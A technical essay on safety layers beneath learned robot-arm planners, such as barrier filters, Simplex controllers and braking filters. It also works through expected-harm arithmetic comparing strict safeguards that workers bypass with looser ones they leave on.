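Let α be 2 per second and suppose the planner commands a steady 0.6 m/s. At 0.7 m the limit is 1.0 m/s, so the filter doesn't change the command. It starts to slow the arm at 0.5 m, and the limit falls to 0.4 m/s at 0.4 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m. The arm keeps slowing as it approaches the 0.2 m line and never reaches it.

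The arm's brakes must also be able to follow this rule, which requires a deceleration of α × v. With α at 2 and a speed of 0.6 m/s, that is 1.2 m/s², within the 2.5 m/s² of the earlier example. With α at 10 it would be 6 m/s², and the arm would overshoot.

A real arm has several parts that can hit things and many directions to move in. The filter then searches for the command u closest to the planner's:

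minimise |u − u_planner|², with the barrier rule satisfied for every guarded part

Agarwal guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and this search takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

People make the search harder because they move. If a worker walks towards the arm at speed w, the rule becomes v ≤ α(x − 0.2) − w. At 0.7 m and 1.6 m/s, v can be at most −0.6 m/s, so the arm has to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. If there is a fixture behind the arm, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. In that case, Agarwal's filter carries out the planner's original command and logs it. The paper reports its reduction in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee.

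A reachability check such as SARA shield avoids this problem because it always has a verified stop available, but the arm can only brake, not move out of the way.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture is an older way to contain complicated software by letting something simpler replace it in time. *GURU* traces it to Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two runs the machine. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on critical systems and to update control software safely during operation. They have since used it in aircraft and spacecraft designs.

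The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe. If the simple controller only brakes the arm, the monitor can use the distance formula to decide when to switch. For an arm moving at 1 m/s, it would switch when a person comes within 1.69 m. SARA shield is in effect a Simplex system whose simple controller performs a braking motion.

The monitor needs a separate rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control only when the system is both safe and stable. If the monitor took over at 1.69 m and handed back at 1.70 m, a worker shifting her weight could make the arm stop and start repeatedly. Handing back at 2 m would prevent most of this, but the arm would stand still for longer.

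Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that output depends on how well engineers know the limits of the simple controller. If the range of situations in which engineers can prove it works is small, the monitor has to take over early. The researchers' system therefore chooses among several simple controllers to suit the situation. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, it stayed safe both when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by copying demonstrations.

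Simplex is attractive for learned planners because nobody has to verify the planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, since complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. The monitor and the simple controller are much smaller than the planner, so engineers have a better chance of checking them thoroughly.

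### Tests beneath learned planners

Römer and colleagues tested a braking filter beneath planners that had learned from human demonstrations. Most were diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a series of movements like those in the demonstrations. The filter turns each series into one smooth path, checks it with the same kind of reachability calculation that SARA shield uses, and slows or stops the arm along that path.

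A real arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each combination of planner, task and filter setting got 30 trials:

| Task | Time in violation without the filter | Time in violation with the filter | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 67% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Handover | 32% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
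| Handover, vision-language-action model | 41% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding | 85% | 0% | 63% | 63% |

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A violation means that the arm could have hit someone too hard under worst-case assumptions, not that it did. The filter uses the same assumptions to decide when to brake, so the counts of zero violations show that it works as designed, but not that people never move faster than the researchers assumed.

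With the braking filter, success barely changed because the arm stayed on the planner's path. The planner also received no direct information about the arm's speed, so slowing down wouldn't give it unfamiliar inputs. On the sorting task, a barrier-function filter reached 43% success, compared with 80% for the braking filter. It often pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the demonstrations, and the planner had trouble recovering.

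The braking filter did less well in simulation. When contact was forbidden, the planner succeeded in 69% of trials with the braking filter and 4% with the barrier filter, compared with 91% with its usual controller and no safeguard. Most of the drop from 91% to 69% came from translating the planner's commands into joint movements, which the braking filter requires. With the translation in place and the safety check off, the success rate was 70%. A plant that already runs such a planner would still see the full drop if it added the filter.

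Agarwal tested the barrier filter with objects the arm was supposed to leave alone, such as a bottle in its way. In simulation with stationary and moving objects, the share of runs in which the arm disturbed an object fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. When only runs with recorded contact counted as disturbances, the share fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small real arm, runs with contact fell from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, and completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

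Better sensing would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one condition, the arm disturbed the object in 46.0% of runs without the filter and 22.4% with it. Perfect knowledge of the object's shape and movement lowered the rate to 18.4%. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximated how each part of the arm would move. In six of 624 runs, the language model that names the object to avoid chose the wrong one, so the filter guarded the wrong object.

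Other filters beneath vision-language-action models show a similar pattern. *VLSA* (2025) reports that its barrier filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% when the planner controlled all the arm's movements. When Agarwal reran that filter on stationary objects, the arm collided in 30.8% of runs, close to the 31.1% implied by *VLSA*'s result. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that filters reduced collisions, but that collision rates stayed high on the grabbing and wiping tasks when the filter had to locate obstacles from camera images.

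A filter can also leave the robot stuck. According to *VLPSA* (2026), failures arise when the filter pushes the arm off its path and the planner keeps trying to pick up an object that the filter won't let it touch. In Agarwal's tests with still objects, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but didn't finish the job rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. On a production line, somebody would have to free the robot each time, which would create a new motive to bypass the filter.

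Only the braking filter of Römer and colleagues comes with a bound for protecting people. A filter that still lets the arm knock over a bottle in a quarter of runs is useful for protecting bottles, but it isn't safe enough to protect a person's hand.

### Harm that no distance rule covers

A robot arm can hurt someone while standing still, and a speed limit does not prevent this. If the planner opens the gripper at the wrong moment, a 5 kg part falling 1.2 m lands with about 59 J of energy, more than 200 times the 0.265 J limit for a free hand.

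A gripper that opens during a fast movement throws the part, and stronger brakes on the arm don't shorten the throw. With the brakes from the earlier example, an arm moving at 5 m/s would have to keep 9.2 m from people, and the part would land well short of them. With brakes four times as strong, the required distance falls to 3.0 m. A part released horizontally at a height of 1.5 m flies for 0.55 seconds and travels 2.8 m, while a worker walking towards the arm covers another 0.9 m. The part could therefore hit her, even though the arm would have stopped in time.

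Only a physical guard can stop a thrown part, so a plant that replaces its fence with a scanner to preserve output weakens the limit on its planner, even if it calculates the safety distance carefully.

Hot and sharp tools also need separate treatment. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites experiments in which the limits in ISO's robot standard were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged tool clamped a hand. When the hand could move away, critical skin injuries began at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. The paper also criticises the final draft of the standard for treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed.

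A soldering iron's tip stays hot after the arm has stopped, so "at rest before contact" is the wrong goal for this tool. The designer has to cover or retract the tip.

Rules that keep robots a safe distance from people don't protect goods either. In 324 attempts during the factory test by Kim and colleagues, the software twice registered a cable as fully inserted before it was, and the cable later came loose. Each repair took about 47 seconds. A planner that ruins parts more often could cost the plant a lot of money without breaking a safety limit.

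### When the bound survives

The bound survives if the safety layer can stop the arm in time without the planner's cooperation. For each design this leads to different conditions:

| Design | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Graded slowing | The speed limit allows for the worst command in one cycle, and the arm stops if a measurement is late or the sensors lose sight of an area where someone could be |
| Prediction | The planner may use forecasts to choose its path, but a worst-case check sets the speed limit |
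| Muting | The planner can't send or change the muting signals, a timer ends each muting, and the arm stays out of reach of the opening in the meantime |
| Automatic restart | The sensors cover every place where a person could be, and several stops in a short time require a manual reset |
| Barrier filter | The arm brakes along a verified path when no command satisfies the rule |
| Simple backup controller | The monitor switches while the backup can still stop the arm, and the backup needs nothing from the planner |

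The planner also mustn't be able to change the safety settings or slow the safety layer down. In Agarwal's system, each call to the vision-language-action model blocks the control loop for 177 milliseconds. If a separation check had to wait for one of these calls, an arm moving at 1 m/s would need another 0.46 m of separation. The check should run on its own processor, or at least have guaranteed time on a shared one.

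Grippers and tools need their own safety functions. For example, the safety layer could let the gripper open only where the part rests on a surface, and the gripper could hold its load when the power fails.

Some of these conditions can fail after the plant updates its planner. A worst-case distance check doesn't depend on how the planner was trained, so it stays valid as long as the new planner doesn't change the arm's load, tools or stopping time. A limit based on forecasts of people's movements may not stay valid, so the plant would have to use worst-case distances until it had enough data to recalibrate the limit.

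## Is a looser safeguard that stays on better than a strict one that is switched off?

These limits on the planner apply only while the safeguard is on. Suppose a plant can choose between a strict safeguard that workers often bypass and a looser one that allows a little more harm but gives them less reason to bypass it. Both meet the robot standards, the looser one by a smaller margin. The looser one can be safer overall, but only if workers bypass the strict one often enough.

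### Expected harm and the break-even point

A simple model gives the expected harm as

H = b × U + (1 − b) × P

Here b is the share of running time when the safeguard is bypassed, U is the harm rate without protection, and P is the harm rate with the safeguard working. In an invented example, U is 100, and P is 1 for the strict safeguard and 3 for the looser one.

If workers bypass the strict safeguard 27% of the time, its expected harm is 0.27 × 100 + 0.73 × 1 = 27.7. The looser safeguard's expected harm is 3 + 97b, where b is the share of the time workers bypass it. This is lower than 27.7 when b is below about 25.5%, so a small drop in bypassing is enough to justify the looser safeguard.

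If workers bypass the strict safeguard only 1% of the time, its expected harm is 1.99. The looser one does more harm even if nobody ever bypasses it, because its harm rate is still 3.

In general, the looser safeguard is better if

b(loose) < [b(strict) × (U − P(strict)) − (P(loose) − P(strict))] / (U − P(loose))

| Strict safeguard bypassed | Its expected harm | Looser one is better if bypassed less than |
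|---|---|---|
| 27% of the time | 27.7 | 25.5% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 8.1% |
| 5% | 5.95 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.99 | Never better |

In the first three rows, the looser safeguard has to prevent 7 to 10 minutes of bypassing in an eight-hour shift. If workers bypass the strict one for less than about 10 minutes a shift, there isn't enough bypassing to prevent.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous a bypass is. If people are careful while the safeguard is off, the unprotected rate might be 10 instead of 100. In that case, if workers bypass the strict safeguard 27% of the time, the looser one would be safer only if they bypassed it less than 6% of the time.

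The same arithmetic applies to protective equipment that people take off. 3M's *Wear time* compares a full-face respirator, which cuts exposure by a factor of 50, with a half-face one, which cuts it by a factor of 10. If the full-face respirator is worn only 80% of the time, its factor falls to 4.6, so a half-face one worn all the time protects better. At 95%, the full-face respirator's factor is 14.5, which is better than the half-face one's. In an example from HSE's *Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection*, taking off hearing protectors rated at 25 decibels for two minutes in an hour reduces their effective protection to 14 decibels.

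### Shares of time and shares of machines

The 27% and 1% are assumed shares of time, not survey results. The IFA survey's similar figure, 27.2%, is a share of machines, and a machine whose door switch someone overrides for ten minutes a week counts the same as one with no working safeguard.

Suppose a plant has 100 machines with the strict safeguard. In line with DGUV's figures, workers have permanently bypassed 10 and temporarily bypass another 17, which they do for an assumed 5% of the running time. The safeguards are then off for about 11% of the total running time. If the plant installs the looser safeguard everywhere and all bypassing stops, expected harm changes like this:

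| Machines | Change per machine | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a permanent bypass | −97 | −970 |
| 17 with temporary bypasses | −2.95 | −50 |
| 73 with no bypass | +2 | +146 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from ten machines, and on 73 others the change only adds harm. The plant would do better to loosen the safeguard only on the machines where people bypass it. A manufacturer can't do that as easily, because it usually has to choose one design before it knows who will use the machine.

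### Bypassing when people are closest

In the model, a minute of bypassing is equally dangerous at any time. But people bypass safeguards most often when clearing faults, a task that brings them close to the robot.

Accident records suggest that much of the harm happens during such work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, 24 of which involved maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these 24 cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) attributes 43% of 369 robot accidents in Korea to maintenance and 46% to abnormal jobs during operation, such as removing foreign matter without properly stopping the robot. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, most studies report that between one-third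 and two-thirds of automation accidents happen while someone is correcting a production disturbance.

None of these figures is a harm rate, because the studies don't report how many hours people spent on each task. They also don't show how many of the workers had bypassed a safeguard.

As an invented example, suppose fault clearance takes up 5% of the time but would account for 81% of the harm without any safeguard. The looser safeguard ends all bypassing during normal production, but workers still bypass it to clear faults:

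| | Strict safeguard | Looser safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed during normal production | 20% of that time | Never |
| Bypassed during fault clearance | 60% of that time | 60% of that time |
| Total time bypassed | 22% | 3% |
| Expected harm | 52.9 | 50.1 |

Bypassing falls by 19 percentage points, but harm falls by only about 5%. The formula still works if b is the share of dangerous situations that occur during a bypass, rather than the share of time the safeguard is bypassed. A plant could estimate b by recording where people are when the safeguard is off. A slow mode for clearing faults might prevent far less bypassing than a faster restart and still prevent more harm.

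### Bruises and deaths

The harm rates also give every injury equal weight. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims. The 15% in which someone missed at least eight days of work made up 91% of the cost, averaging about $48,000 per claim, compared with about $800 for the others. Compensation costs are a crude measure of suffering, and some of the claims were for strains from lifting, but the figures show that a few severe injuries can make up most of the total.

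This can change which safeguard is better. Suppose a severe injury counts 60 times as much as a minor one, and the looser safeguard's two extra injuries are bruises from slow contact while all the others are severe. If workers bypass the strict safeguard only 1% of the time, the looser one is now better as long as they bypass it less than 0.97% of the time.

The strict safeguard can be better if the looser one lets through a rare but severe hazard, such as a part thrown past a scanner that has replaced a fence. If the two extra injuries are severe, the one injury the strict safeguard lets through is minor, and only 5 of the 100 injuries without protection are severe, the strict safeguard is better even if workers bypass it 27% of the time.

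### A planner that misbehaves at the worst moment

An average is also valid only if the planner's harmful commands are unrelated to bypassing. If workers bypass the safeguard 1% of the time, a harmful command issued at a random time has a 1% chance of coming during a bypass.

Someone who has broken into the robot's controls could wait until the safeguard is bypassed. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough. If the attacker is patient, reducing bypassing from 27% to 1% mostly delays the attack.

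A learned planner could have a similar problem without anyone intending it. A worker leaning into the fixture while the robot runs may be rare in its training data, so the planner may make more mistakes in exactly that situation. Nobody can easily say how many more. When such probabilities are unknown, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest maximum expected loss. Here are the two extremes:

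| Safeguard | Harmful commands spread evenly over time | All harmful commands come during a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, bypassed 1% of the time | 1.99 | 100 |
| Looser, never bypassed | 3 | 3 |
| Looser, bypassed 0.5% of the time | 3.5 | 100 |

Worst-case reasoning therefore favours a safeguard that workers never bypass over a stricter one that they do. If workers bypass both, neither limits the harm at the worst moment. The 3 in the last column also assumes that the looser safeguard works equally well against every command. If its distance measurement is sometimes out of date, the planner could issue its most harmful command at that moment.

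The distinction affects how a plant should divide a limited budget among its cells. *Nature plays with dice* compares protection against chance with protection against an opponent. The best policy against chance is to spend the money where it has the most effect, which could mean fixing the ten permanently bypassed machines. The best policy against an opponent is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

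### Safeguards out of service in other industries

Nuclear plants regularly take safety equipment out of service for maintenance while the reactor is running. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, describes two ways of tracking the risk. One compares the risk at that moment with the normal level, and the other adds up the extra risk over time:

extra risk = (risk now − normal risk) × duration

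One example of the first method is a rule that a plant never voluntarily exceeds 20 times its normal risk. A bypass that raises the harm rate to 100 times normal would break that rule immediately. Under the second method, ten minutes of that bypass adds as much expected harm as 16.5 hours of normal running, which might still be acceptable if it happened once a year.

Weglian says that most American utilities are moving towards the cumulative method, which is usually less strict. Some limits on duration remain. Under one programme, a plant may use the calculation to keep equipment out of service for longer, up to 30 days. In *Application of PRA in Risk-informed Risk Management*, Wu (2014) proposes separate limits on the increase in risk from each outage and on the total increase over a year. A robot plant could similarly limit both the worst moment and the average.

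It also matters whether anyone knows that the safeguard is off. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, count known downtime separately from hidden faults, because operators often take extra precautions or stop production during known downtime. A hidden fault lasts, on average, half the interval between tests. If the same is true of permanent bypasses, one would last about six months with yearly inspections and about two weeks with monthly ones. More frequent inspections therefore reduce b without loosening the safeguard, though they will miss most short bypasses.

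The process industry's standard, in an extract quoted by the control-system maker Schneider Electric, lets a plant keep operating with a safety device bypassed only if other measures adequately reduce the risk. In a robot cell, such a measure could be a second sensor that slows the arm near people even when somebody has overridden the door switch. If this cut the harm rate during a bypass, when the danger is greatest, from 100 to 20, the expected harm from a strict safeguard bypassed 27% of the time would fall from 27.7 to 6.1.

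### The case for designing for actual use

A strict safeguard doesn't protect workers while it is switched off. EUROGIP reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from bypassed safeguards, some of them fatal. If a slightly looser design would keep many of those safeguards on, insisting on the strict one means accepting injuries that the looser one could prevent.

EU law partly supports this view. According to IBF Solutions, the new Machinery Regulation requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. Manufacturers who learn that people regularly bypass a safeguard must analyse why and, if necessary, take measures.

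Economists have made a similar argument about regulation. According to Jones (1989), *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised that an agency unable to enforce a standard fully should usually choose a less strict one. Their model has a fixed penalty for violations, and Jones shows that the advice depends on how the penalty is structured. If a small violation carries the same penalty as a large one, a firm that can't quite comply has little reason to come close. Bypassing a door switch is similarly all or nothing, since a worker who wants to cut a delay by 20 seconds can't remove just part of the protection.

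### The case for holding to the worst case

The looser safeguard adds some harm from the first day, but nobody has measured the predicted drop in bypassing on robots. The extra harm also reaches workers who never bypassed a safeguard, and it may grow if the plant later installs a less reliable planner.

But the added harm from a wrong prediction depends on how common bypassing already is. If workers bypass the looser safeguard as often as the strict one, expected harm rises by about 5% when the bypass rate is 27%, and doubles when the rate is 1%. A plant with widespread bypassing therefore risks relatively little by trying the looser design, while a plant where bypassing is rare should keep the strict one and investigate its few bypasses.

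The worst-case argument is stronger for a learned planner, because its average risk can be low even if it fails when people are closest. A sensible design therefore keeps a limit that also works during a bypass, such as the second sensor.

### Avoiding the choice

A plant doesn't have to choose between the two if a design saves output without raising the harm rate while the safeguard is on. In the formula, P is then the same for both designs, so any reduction in bypassing is a gain, and if bypassing doesn't change, the plant still has the extra output. One example is moving the reset button closer to where people work, provided they can still see the whole cell from it. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the ideal as a protective device that workers don't notice because it doesn't affect their pace or the quality of the product, but adds that this isn't always possible.

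Graded slowing can come close when its speed limit accounts for every command. However, the same bound doesn't guarantee the same harm rate, because the arm spends more time moving near people and a sensor fault has more chances to hurt someone. If this raised the harm rate from 1 to 1.1, preventing only about half a minute of bypassing per shift would offset the increase, compared with up to ten minutes for the looser safeguard.
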